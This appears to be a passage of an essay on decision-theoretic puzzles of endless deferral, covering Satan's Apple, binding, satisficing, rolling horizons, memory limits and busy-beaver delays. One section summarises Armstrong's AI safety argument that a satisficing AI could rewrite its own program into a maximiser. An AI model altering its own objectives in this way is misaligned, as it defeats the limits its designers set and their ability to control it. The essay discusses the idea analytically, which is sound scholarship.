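*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds numbers to the story. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and each piece is worth its size to Eve. Expulsion is worth −10 to her. Satan speeds up his offers so that he has made them all within two minutes. If Eve takes only the first n pieces, she gets 1 − 2^(−n), as on the bounded curve. If she takes them all, she gets 1 − 10 = −9, which is much worse than taking none.

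Satan asks her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking this piece gives her more apple and she can still stay. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave whether or not she takes this piece, so taking it still gives her more apple. Taking the piece is better in both cases, and the same is true of every piece.

If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she can reject this argument. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to someone choosing an outfit for a party who has a pair of green pants that go better with everything than any other pair. If there are finitely many outfits, the best one must include the green pants, because they would improve any outfit without them. This reasoning no longer works with infinitely many outfits, because there may be no best one. Eve can choose a large finite number of pieces, although one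 more would always have been slightly better.

Deciding piece by piece is harder. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is sure her present choice doesn't affect her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. A plan she can revise doesn't help. She may announce that she will stop after the first million pieces, but once she has taken them, she has the same reason as before to take another.

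Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so the best he can do for Eve is to take piece 37. All the others reason the same way, and together they get her expelled. If adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, his refusal would be evidence that they will refuse too. Evidential decision theorists count such evidence as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues don't, because they are causal decision theorists, who count only what a choice brings about.

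Eve's position changes if her choices do influence one another. If she believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she ought to refuse it. Binding, a commitment that her later selves cannot revise, would be better still, because Eve could then commit to taking the first million pieces and no others.

The commitment has to be extremely reliable. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with a point about small slips. If Eve, after refusing a piece, has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she is certain to take infinitely many pieces over infinitely many offers. At the button, slips of this kind would help an agent that always means to wait. With the same small chance of pressing by accident at each step, it eventually presses with probability 1, and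 its expected payoff on the bounded curve is about 0.9999998.

Satan's Apple is harder than the button in another way. An agent that correctly foresaw that it would otherwise wait forever would press the button. But taking the next piece is better for Eve whatever she does later, so correctly predicting her own behaviour doesn't stop her from taking infinitely many pieces.

### Whether binding excuses the theory

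Arntzenius and colleagues don't count Eve's ruin against decision theory, because it happens only to agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham calls the general claim behind this the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents that can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. He rejects the principle because offering Eve a binding commitment gives her extra options, which changes the problem. Good advice in the new problem doesn't excuse the theory's bad advice in the original. He adds that being omniscient would help too, but we can't ignore a theory's bad results for agents who aren't omniscient.

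Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. He then describes theories that do avoid it without binding, including cohesive decision theory. This theory evaluates complete strategies by the agent's initial beliefs and values, then has the agent do whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation, so the agent in effect does what it would have bound itself to do. Meacham also points out that causal decision theory fails by its own standard in Satan's Apple, because from Eve's point of view at the start, a rule that makes her take the first 100 pieces and then stop has a much higher expected value than following causal decision theory.

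Since some problems have no best option, Meacham adds a provision for near-optimal choices. An agent may choose anything within a tiny distance of the supremum or, if there is no finite supremum, anything above some very high level. With this provision, he says in a footnote, cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop taking pieces at some point but doesn't oblige her to.

The same weakness lets an agent at the button keep waiting. With a tolerance of 0.01, the strategies of pressing at step 7 and pressing at step 8 are both near-optimal, so the agent may wait at step 7. At step 8 it may wait again, because pressing at step 9 is also near-optimal. An agent that keeps switching to the next strategy acts permissibly at every step and never presses. Cohesive decision theory with a tolerance therefore doesn't require endless waiting, but it doesn't seem to prevent it either.

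The theory also evaluates strategies as if the agent were sure to follow them, which Meacham admits can lead to bad advice. An alcoholic may enjoy the atmosphere of the local bar but expect to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace such puzzles to "discontinuity at infinity". A sequence of ever better choices converges to a limiting choice worth far less than their values suggest. In the button case, the limiting choice is never to press.

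They consider binding as a solution. They also consider a model of deliberation in which Eve revises her expectations about her own behaviour as she works out what they imply. If she thinks she will stop at some point, taking the current piece looks better. But if she thinks she will almost certainly take every later piece, she treats taking this one as a sign that she will take them all, so refusing it looks better. Her expectations settle only when she is certain, for each piece, whether she would take it.

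Stopping after a hundred pieces is stable in this model, but so are stopping after a million and taking every piece. Deliberation of this kind can therefore end in a sensible stopping point without favouring any particular one. It also relies on a peculiarity of the model, which is that a probability of zero never changes. Once Eve is certain that she will refuse a piece, she goes on expecting to refuse it even though taking it would be better. Bartha and colleagues conclude that if the proposed solutions fail, the examples show that money pump arguments, which infer irrationality from a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off, are invalid.

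### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen defended another approach, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted it, even if a fresh comparison would favour something else. According to Meacham, rules of this kind, including Michael Bratman's and David Gauthier's, require Eve to stop at a given point if she planned or committed herself beforehand to stop there. In the button case, a tolerance lets the agent accept a plan that isn't the best, and its resolve then keeps it from switching to a later one.

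Meacham distinguishes binding as an extra option from binding as the strength to carry out a plan, and argues that such strength alone wouldn't help an agent that follows standard decision theory. Refusing a better option violates the theory even if the agent planned to refuse it, so an agent that always obeys the theory can't carry out such a plan. A resolute agent therefore has to give up the demand that each choice be the best one available at the time.

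The main argument for keeping to a plan is that the agent does better by its own standards. In the button example, an agent that keeps to a plan to press at step 7 gets 0.992, while one with the same values and beliefs that reconsiders at every step gets 0. An obvious objection is that, at step 7, pressing at step 8 would be better still, and an earlier decision doesn't change that.

In the button case, the resolute agent can reasonably answer that pressing at step 8 is better only if it will press then, and that if it reconsiders at step 7, it will have the same reason to reconsider at step 8. This answer is much weaker in Satan's Apple, because another piece is worth having whatever Eve does next.

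The loss from keeping to a plan also varies greatly between problems. The agent that presses at step 7 forgoes less than 0.01, however long it might have waited. In the gamble with the growing prize, a player who planned to stop after 99 wins and has just won the 99th could add about 6 × 10^25 to the expected payoff by tossing once more.

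## Stopping at a level that is good enough

An agent can also press the button at the first step where the payoff reaches a fixed level. If the level is below the supremum, this rule works on both curves, including the linear one, where a tolerance fails. With a level of 1,000, the agent presses at step 1,000 on the linear curve.

### Simon's aspiration level

Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Standard theory assumed that people could list the possible outcomes of every option, put a value on each and work out how likely each one was. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in complicated choices. He suggested that people often just sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at their options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory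 outcomes.

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much, without finding out whether a later buyer would have paid $25,000. Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that the next eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can go about 10^24 ways. When he looked only for a clearly good move, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

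It is hard to predict which good move a chess player will find first. But offers for a house arrive in a definite order, as do the payoffs at the button, so an agent with a fixed level presses at a definite time.

| The agent presses at the first step where the payoff is | Bounded curve | Linear curve |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | step 1 | step 1 |
| at least 0.99 | step 7 | step 1 |
| at least 1 | never | step 1 |
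| at least 1,000 | never | step 1,000 |
| within 0.01 of the supremum | step 7 | never |
| at least 99 per cent of the supremum | step 7 | never |

On the bounded curve, a level of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01 lead to the same step, but an agent with a tolerance has to know the supremum. An agent with a level needs to look only at the present payoff, but it can't be sure that its level is attainable unless it knows the supremum. Suppose every payoff on the bounded curve is 2 per cent lower, so that the curve rises towards 0.98. An agent with a level of 0.99 now waits forever, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 still presses at step 7 and gets about 0.972.

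A level equal to the supremum has the same effect as a tolerance of zero. Bertram's prisoner, whose chance of release follows the bounded curve, would toss on day 7 if a 99 per cent chance were good enough for him, but would never toss if he insisted on certainty.

### Fixed levels and relative levels

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed threshold, while in comparative satisficing it must be reasonably close to the best that the agent could bring about. They can require different actions. If things are already above the threshold, absolute-level satisficing requires no improvement, while comparative satisficing still requires a reasonable share of the best possible improvement. If the agent can't reach the threshold, absolute-level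 satisficing requires it to do as much as it can, while comparative satisficing requires less.

Only an absolute level works when the supremum is infinite. A relative level fails on the linear curve, as a tolerance does, because 99 per cent of an infinite supremum is still infinite. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, quotes two formulas by Ben Bradley. In the comparative formula, an act is right if its utility plus some fixed number n is at least the utility of an act that maximizes utility. This formula can't be applied at the button, because no act there maximizes utility. We can repair it on the bounded curve, but not on the linear one, by measuring from the supremum, which turns n into the tolerance of an epsilon-optimal plan.

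In the absolute formula, an act is right if its utility is at least n or if it maximizes utility. The second condition covers agents who can't reach n. But if n is 1 on the bounded curve, no pressing time reaches n and none maximizes utility, so no pressing time is right. Hurka's requirement that such an agent do as much as possible brings back the original problem, because the agent can always do a little more by waiting.

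Hurka finds absolute levels attractive when the good is pleasure or contentment. On this view, nobody has to fetch a free chocolate bar for someone who is already content. He rejects comparative satisficing for these goods because it would allow someone who could end another person's pain without giving anything up to relieve only part of it. For achievement he prefers maximizing, since he doubts that a Bach or an Einstein may stop after a small effort. The absolute view would not always let Landesman's trustees act sooner. If the people they could help would stay below the threshold whatever the trust did, the trustees would have to do the most good they could, and so would wait as long as a maximizer.

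### Levels that move

Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, though he called this principle vague. A falling level helps someone who began by asking for too much, because repeated failure eventually lowers the level until some available option is satisfactory. A rising level can make options that were satisfactory no longer so.

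| Aspiration level at step t | Payoff curve | The agent presses at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + t/2 | linear | step 200 |
| 100 + t | linear | never |
| the payoff for pressing one step later | either | never |
| 1 − 1/(t + 2) | bounded | step 2 |
| 1.5 − 0.1t | bounded | step 6 |
| 1 + 2^(−t) | bounded | never |

Whether the level rises or falls, the agent presses if the payoff catches up with the level and never presses if the level stays above every payoff. For example, an agent never presses if its level is always slightly above the present payoff, or if it starts with a level of 10 on the linear curve and adds another 10 each time the payoff reaches the level.

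Such an agent is plausible. In a footnote to *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz writes that people's standards for what is good enough tend to rise with their expectations. He calls this potentially tragic, because it can stop people from appreciating how well their lives are going. He thinks it is rational to aim higher as more becomes attainable, but finds it less clear why people should also become harder to satisfy.

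Simon's principle doesn't determine whether the level should rise or fall at the button. Each step brings a better payoff than any before it, which looks like success and would raise the level. But an agent that hasn't yet found a payoff it will accept could equally count the search as a failure and lower the level.

In an appendix, Simon works out the best level for a house seller who knows how likely each offer is on each day. The seller should accept any offer above the price they could expect if they waited and chose their later levels well. At the button, the agent can obtain the promised value by waiting, which is 1 on the bounded curve and infinite on the linear curve. No payoff reaches a level set that high. Simon's formula gives a meaningful answer only if the expected receipts from later days add up to a finite sum, for instance because offers fall quickly or the seller discounts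 heavily, or if there is a last day on which the seller is certain to sell. A patient maximizer at the button has no last day and doesn't discount. It has to accept less than this calculation would recommend in order to press at all.

### What has to be good enough

A fixed level makes the agent press only if the agent compares it with the payoff it can collect now. If an agent with a level of 0.99 compares it with the promised value instead, waiting is good enough at every step on both curves, so the agent waits forever and collects nothing.

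Applying the level to the agent's latest plan is also risky. As with a tolerance, an agent that re-plans at every step can keep switching to a later plan that is also good enough and never carry one out.

Tenenbaum points out in *Acting and satisficing* (2015) that most plausible versions of satisficing permit but do not require an agent to settle for a good enough option. On these versions, a seller with a satisfactory offer may take it, but may just as reasonably hold out for more. The button agent may likewise plan to press at step 7, step 8,000 or step 10^100. If it considers plans in no particular order and happens to think of step 8,000 first, it can stop searching there. It presses at step 7 only if it examines the payoffs as they arrive and has to take the first one that reaches its level.

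When payoffs are random, the level can apply to the payoff itself or to its average. The table compares two players of triple-or-nothing, where each toss triples the stake or wipes it out. Both players use a level of 1,000.

| What has to reach 1,000 | When the player stops, if still winning | Chance of getting there | Stake if so | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stake in hand | after 7 tosses | 1 in 128 | 2,187 | about 17 |
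| The expected payoff of the plan | after 18 tosses | 1 in 262,144 | about 387 million | about 1,478 |

The first player has the best possible chance of leaving with at least 1,000, but that chance is still poor. The second player's plan is excellent in expected value, but the player almost always leaves with nothing. On the button's two curves, where nothing is random, an agent that sets a level below the supremum is guaranteed to collect at least that much, but random payoffs remove this guarantee.

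### Giving up one search for the sake of others

Schmidtz treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimizer keeps looking until they have seen everything, run out of time, or judged that looking further isn't worth the trouble. Both may choose the same meal, but for different reasons and with different information. The satisficer doesn't need to estimate the chance that a better meal lies further along the line.

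He thinks satisficing is rational because people have many aims. He calls finding a good house a local aim, and making one's life as a whole go well the global aim. Limiting the local search leaves time and energy for everything else. His friend Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house Rosenberg saw scored 85 per cent, so he bought it.

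This defence of satisficing doesn't apply to the button agent, because its local aim is its only aim and pressing early doesn't free time for anything else. Schmidtz has a separate answer for Pollock's EverBetter Wine. The immortal owner might decide to drink the wine by the end of the year and then choose New Year's Eve. He can't justify choosing that date over the next day, but he can justify picking some date, because otherwise he would never drink the wine.

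This works only if the owner keeps to the limit. On New Year's Eve, he could pick a date in January instead, and that would also be better than never drinking the wine. Schmidtz allows people to change a stopping rule when they learn something. A buyer who is shocked to find a satisfactory house within five minutes may conclude that their standard was too low. But the owner knew from the start that the wine would be better in January, so he has learned nothing that would justify a new limit.

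Tenenbaum wants to show that satisficing can be rational even when it doesn't help the agent maximize anything. He calls this "proper" satisficing, and bases his argument for it on long projects with no exact requirements. In his example, Mary wants to run a marathon, but she also likes to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than go out to train, and one second makes no significant difference to her training. If she reasons this way every time, she never trains or runs the marathon, which she regards as clearly unacceptable. Tenenbaum concludes that each of her choices may be rational even though her conduct as a whole is not.

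He therefore evaluates Mary's conduct both at each moment and over the whole period. At each moment, she may either do what she most prefers or train instead. Over the whole period, she has to train often enough to be ready for the race. No exact number of training sessions counts as enough, and there is no greatest amount of singing that is compatible with the marathon, so she can't maximize and can only do enough of both.

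This describes the button agent's failure well. Every deferral is permissible, never pressing is unacceptable, and the agent may press even though it would prefer to wait one more step. But Mary eventually runs out of time to train, whereas the button agent can still press after any number of deferrals, so it has not failed at any finite step. Mary's individual delays also make no significant difference, while each deferral at the button raises the payoff for pressing. On Tenenbaum's account, therefore, the agent may press, but there is no step by which it must. His refusal to set a precise threshold suits Mary's vague aims, but Simon's procedure stops the agent because its threshold is precise.

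### Satisficers as disguised optimizers

*We Are Optimizers* defends the opposite view, that people who satisfice rationally are optimizing at some level. It considers an endless series of offers for a house, each 20 per cent higher than the one before. No offer is best, because the seller could always wait for the next. The paper concludes that someone who stops for this reason regards the offers as equal in the relevant sense, so stopping at any of them counts as optimal.

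That is hard to accept, because the hundredth offer is about 69 million times the first. On the linear curve, the same reasoning would make it optimal to press at step 0, which yields no more than never pressing. The paper adds that if one step brings a larger improvement than any other, it is optimal to stop there. On the bounded curve, the largest improvement is the first, from 0 to 0.5, so the agent would have to press at step 1 and give up half of the attainable value.

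Another part of the argument is more plausible. People can settle for a good enough list of options and then choose the best one on it. If the button agent decides to consider only steps 0 to 20, its best choice is to press at step 20. The agent presses at that step whether we call this optimizing or satisficing.

Simon assigned a payoff of 1 to satisfactory outcomes and 0 to unsatisfactory ones, so we can also describe a satisficer as maximizing this simpler payoff. If the satisfactory level is 1,000 on the linear curve, pressing at any step from 1,000 on yields 1, so all of these plans are best. But waiting at step 1,000 also keeps the promised value at 1, so pressing and waiting tie there and at every later step. Like Fred, whose answers always tied, the agent may end up with nothing unless it has a rule for breaking ties, such as Simon's instruction to take the first satisfactory option.

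*How to think about satisficing* distinguishes two reasons for choosing less than the best. Some people aim at the best but choose something less good because another consideration outweighs that aim. True satisficers reject the better option because the good enough one gives them what they want. A patient maximizer that adopts a level of 1,000 to avoid waiting forever belongs in the first group. It still wants more than 1,000, so it has a motive to abandon the level once it gets there.

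### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an AI system designed to satisfice might turn itself into a maximizer. The satisficer in his example values paperclips and aims for an expected utility of 9, which it reaches if, for instance, it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. If it can easily rewrite its own program, becoming a maximizer is a simple way to reach that target. A maximizer's expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's, and the maximizer can then find and carry out a strategy. Armstrong concluded that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers rule out every variant of this move.

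A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to change. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another reader replied that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer already.

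Other readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if it already expects to reach its target. Armstrong answered that if remaining a satisficer were always enough to satisfy it, it would be content to remain one and end up "never getting anything done". The same happens to a button agent that applies its level to the promised value.

Much of the discussion was about what the level limits. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a chance of 10^(−100) of making 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is 10. If the system gets no extra value from paperclips beyond the ninth, that gamble is almost worthless to it, and it would have good reason not to become a maximizer that takes such gambles. Armstrong replied that this system is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. It might put enormous resources into making sure that it has nine paperclips. He and one of his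 critics eventually agreed that they were using "satisficer" for different designs.

No time to press the button has the highest expected utility, so Armstrong's premise that a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility fails here. On the bounded curve, a satisficer that presses once the value reaches 0.99 gets about 0.992, while a maximizer that reconsiders at every step never presses and gets 0. A satisficer that correctly predicted this would not rewrite itself as a maximizer. One that expected the maximizer to get 1 might do so, and would then never press.

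## Limited look-ahead and limited memory

Limits on computation do not by themselves make an agent press the button. An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and replans at every step never presses. An agent with little memory and no clock can't wait a long time and then press, but it can wait forever, because always waiting takes almost no memory.

### Work now, holiday later

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an ideal agent, AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and learns by weighing every computable hypothesis about its environment. The definition leaves open how far ahead the agent should plan. In a passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter shows why it can't simply plan for an unlimited future.

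In his example, the agent either works or rests each day. Work earns nothing, but after s days of work in a row, the agent can rest for s² days and receive a reward of 1 on each. With a lifetime of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100, which earns 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would earn only 72 in the same lifetime.

| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Total reward |
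|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| unlimited | all of them | 0 |

In each of these finite lifetimes, the agent works first, and it works longer if its lifetime is longer. So on any given day, an agent with a long enough lifetime is still working. Hutter's immortal agent does each day what agents with very long lifetimes would do that day, so it works every day and earns nothing. Hutter adds that an agent that had to learn the rule first would probably end up doing the same.

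Good plans do exist for an unlimited lifetime, such as alternating two days of work with four days off, which would earn an infinite total. The immortal agent misses such plans because its own plan is the limit of the best plans for longer and longer lifetimes, and that limit is far worse than any of them. Bartha and colleagues found the same discontinuity at infinity in Satan's Apple.

Judging the agent by its average reward per day doesn't help. Hutter points out that an average over an infinite future doesn't depend on any finite stretch at the beginning, so the agent could waste its first million days without lowering its score.

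### A fixed end date and a rolling horizon

A fixed end date makes the agent press on that date, as it does when it considers only steps 0 to 20. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call this a fixed lifetime and show that it never leads an agent to change its plan. But someone has to choose the date, and Hutter notes that the lifetime usually isn't known in advance, since people often decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs.

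A rolling horizon avoids that choice by moving the end date one step later at every step. Lattimore and Hutter show that this can fail badly, using an example close to the button problem. An agent can collect a reward once or postpone it, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The agent considers only the present step and the next one. At first it plans to collect 2/3 at the next step. When that step comes, it plans to collect 3/4 one step later, and it keeps postponing forever, so it never collects anything.

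With any rolling horizon of at least one step, the best time to press the button is always the end of the horizon, so the agent keeps postponing the press, like the agent that always plans to wait 100 more steps. An agent that can't look ahead at all does better, because it compares pressing now with getting nothing. It presses by step 1 and gets 0.5 on the bounded curve.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports similar behaviour in a simulation where an agent could stay with an immediate reward or leave to collect a better one later. In one test with hyperbolic discounting, which penalizes the first few steps of delay most heavily, the agent always planned to stay for one more step and then leave, so it never left.

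Game-playing programs also often search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think serious procrastination is rare among them, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this kind of inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. Correcting that mistake would make an agent with a rolling horizon press the button. If the agent starts at step 1 and looks d steps ahead, it waits whenever it foresees a press within its horizon, because pressing later earns a higher reward, and otherwise it presses now. A fixed schedule fits this rule only if the agent is ready to press at every (d + 1)th step. For example, an agent that looks one step ahead would be ready to press at every odd step or at every even step, so it presses at step 1 or step 2.

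A patient maximizer with an unlimited horizon has no such schedule, because any later press gives it a reason to wait. In this case, a limited horizon therefore forces a press within d + 1 steps, but the payoff may be poor. An agent that looks 99 steps ahead could press at step 100 or at step 1, and both are consistent with its predictions. Lattimore and Hutter treat the general problem as a game between the agent's successive selves and prove that, under their assumptions, a rational policy exists for an agent that knows it is inconsistent.

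### A rolling horizon in Hutter's example

A rolling horizon works well in Hutter's example, even without this kind of foresight. Suppose the agent considers the next 100 days, including today, and rests whenever working and resting look equally good. On the first day, it plans to work for 10 days and rest for 90. After 10 days of work, it could rest for all of the next 100 days. An eleventh day of work would leave it only 99 days off within that horizon, so it stops working. It then takes its 100 days off and starts again.

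| Days the agent considers, including today | Spell of work | Holiday | Share of days with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 |
| 4 | 2 days | 4 days | 67 per cent |
| 100 | 10 days | 100 days | 91 per cent |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 10,000 days | 99 per cent |

The agent stops working because rewards come one day at a time. Once it has earned enough days off to fill its horizon, more work can't improve any outcome it considers. In the button problem, the whole payoff comes at once, and the agent can always get a larger one by pressing later within its horizon.

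Hutter also discusses a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people aged k usually don't plan more than about k years ahead. In his example, such an agent does better as it gets older. If it starts a spell of work when it is 100 days old, it works for 11 days and rests for 121, then works for 16 and rests for 256, then works for 23 and rests for 529. Faced with the button, it still never presses it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* adds that for every horizon, some task needs a larger one, which is a further reason not to rely on a longer horizon.

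### Counting with a few states

Suppose instead that the agent has only k memory states, starts at step 1, uses no randomness and sees nothing change while it waits. Its current state determines whether it presses and, if it waits, which state comes next. After k steps of waiting, it must return to a state it has already been in, and it then repeats the same cycle of waiting forever. The agent therefore presses within the first k steps or never.

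Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012), in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games*, use the same reasoning for strategies that only count steps. They divide such a strategy into an initial phase, whose memory states occur once, and a periodic phase, whose states recur. If the agent ever presses, it does so by the end of its first pass through the periodic phase.

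This limits how late the agent can press but doesn't guarantee that it will press, since an agent that always waits needs only one state. With a larger memory, an agent can wait longer before pressing, but it can also wait forever in more complicated ways.

The latest possible press can also be very late, because k bits of memory provide 2^k states. Three bits are enough to press at step 7 on the bounded curve, and ten are enough to press at step 1,024. On the logarithmic curve, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 presses at about step 2.7 × 10^43, for which 145 bits, or about 18 bytes, are enough. A memory limit that allows a useful delay can therefore also allow one longer than anyone could wait.

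The argument no longer applies if the agent can see the payoff rise. It could then press at the first payoff of at least 0.99, using a single memory state, because it would not need to count steps. But if it sees the payoff only to three decimal places, every payoff on the bounded curve looks like 1.000 from step 11 on. Its observations then stop changing, so an agent with k states presses by step 10 + k or never.

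### The longest finite delays

A short program can delay its press for much longer if it has unlimited space to write in. The standard model of such a program is a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Suppose the agent starts a Turing machine on a blank tape and presses when it halts. Although the machine's rules are fixed, what it writes on the tape can keep growing, so it need never repeat itself.

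For a given number of states, the longest finite delay is a busy beaver number. Tibor Radó introduced these numbers in 1962. The busy beaver number S(n) is the most steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts.

| States | Longest run that ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown, but more than 2↑↑↑5 |

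In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out a machine that ran longer and still halted. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that no such machine exists, using Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Thirteen of them needed individual proofs, including Skelet #1, which settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

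A five-state Turing machine takes about 44 bits to specify, and a plain 44-bit counter still allows a longer delay, reaching about 1.8 × 10^13. With six states, the Turing machine allows a far longer delay than the counter. It takes about 56 bits to specify, and a 56-bit counter reaches about 7 × 10^16, but the six-state record is more than 2↑↑↑5, a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

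No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, and Alan Turing proved that no general method for this exists. Particular cases can also be very hard. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if it finds an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that no such number exists. An agent running this machine has a precise and very short stopping rule, but finding out whether it would ever press is as hard as settling the conjecture.

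A limited tape restores the earlier bound. A machine with n states and L cells of tape has at most n × L × 2^L different configurations, so it either halts within that many steps or never halts. With 5 states and 20 cells, the bound is about 105 million steps.

### Pressing at random

Randomness lets an agent stop without a clock, as in the earlier plan to press with probability 0.005 at every step. An agent that presses with any fixed probability p at every step from step 1 on is certain to press eventually, and it needs only one memory state. On the bounded curve, its average shortfall from the supremum is

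p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 + p(1 − p)²/8 + ... = p/(1 + p),

so the plan is worth 1/(1 + p).

To stay within a tolerance of 0.01, the agent must press with a probability p of at most 1/99 at each step. At p = 1/99, it presses at step 99 on average, whereas with a clock it could press at step 7. Without a clock, it can't distinguish the first few steps, where pressing loses the most, from later ones, so it has to use the same low probability at every step.

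The cost of having no clock depends on how fast the payoff rises. The table compares the two methods for a tolerance of 0.01.

| Payoff for pressing at step t | Press with a clock | Average press without a clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−t), the bounded curve | step 7 | step 99 |
| 1 − 1/(t + 1) | step 99 | about step 529 |
| 1 − 1/ln(t + e) | about step 2.7 × 10^43 | about step 4.9 × 10^43 |

On the logarithmic curve, the average wait less than doubles. Pressing at half or twice the average time hardly changes the payoff, so random variation in the pressing time does little harm.

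A few extra memory states greatly shorten the wait on the bounded curve. The agent can go through r phases, leaving each with the same probability p at every step, and press when it leaves the last one. The average shortfall is then (p/(1 + p))^r. For a tolerance of 0.01, the average wait is 99 steps with one phase, 18 with two, about 11 with three, and just under 9 with four. With seven phases, p can be 1, so the agent just counts to 7.

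On the linear curve, pressing with probability p at each step is worth 1/p on average. The agent can make this as large as it likes but not infinite, and the same is true of every random machine with a fixed number of states that is certain to press. From any state it can reach, such a machine has at least a fixed positive chance of pressing within the next k steps, where k is its number of states, so very long waits are too rare to make the average infinite. Lotteries with infinite expected payoffs need an unlimited number of different pressing times, and so unlimited memory.

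Statisticians have found that randomness can replace memory in other problems too. In one, a machine with a few memory states reads a stream of data and must decide which of two hypotheses is true. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020) describes Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover's result that, for any memory size, there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size does barely better than a coin toss, while a randomized machine is almost always right. Earlier methods needed very few states because their rules changed over time, but keeping track of time takes unlimited memory.

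Randomizing may itself require memory, however. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) points out that storing random bits uses up memory. An agent that has only a fair coin can get a small enough p by tossing it seven times within a step and pressing if all seven tosses land heads, which happens with probability 1/128. Six tosses give 1/64, which is too large. The agent needs about seven states to keep track of the tosses, which would have been enough to count to step 7.

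Random stopping can also work where a clock does not. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) discusses a game in which one player hides behind a bush and wants to run home without being hit by the opponent's only snowball. At each step, the first player hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws. A throw hits the first player if they are running, but if they are hiding, it uses up the snowball and they can then run home safely.

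A player who runs with probability epsilon at every step gets home with probability at least 1 − epsilon, whatever the opponent does. This plan is therefore epsilon-optimal, and it needs no memory. No strategy guarantees success, because a player who always hides never gets home, and the opponent might throw at any step when the player might run. For example, a plan to run at step 7 would fail against an opponent who knew it.

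### How much memory a near-optimal plan needs

These examples raise a general question about memory, which mathematicians have studied for decision processes with countably many states. In these processes, an agent chooses actions and chance partly determines what happens next. A "state" is the situation in the world and doesn't include the agent's memory. An agent with a memoryless strategy chooses based only on the current state, while an agent with a step counter can also use the number of steps that have passed.

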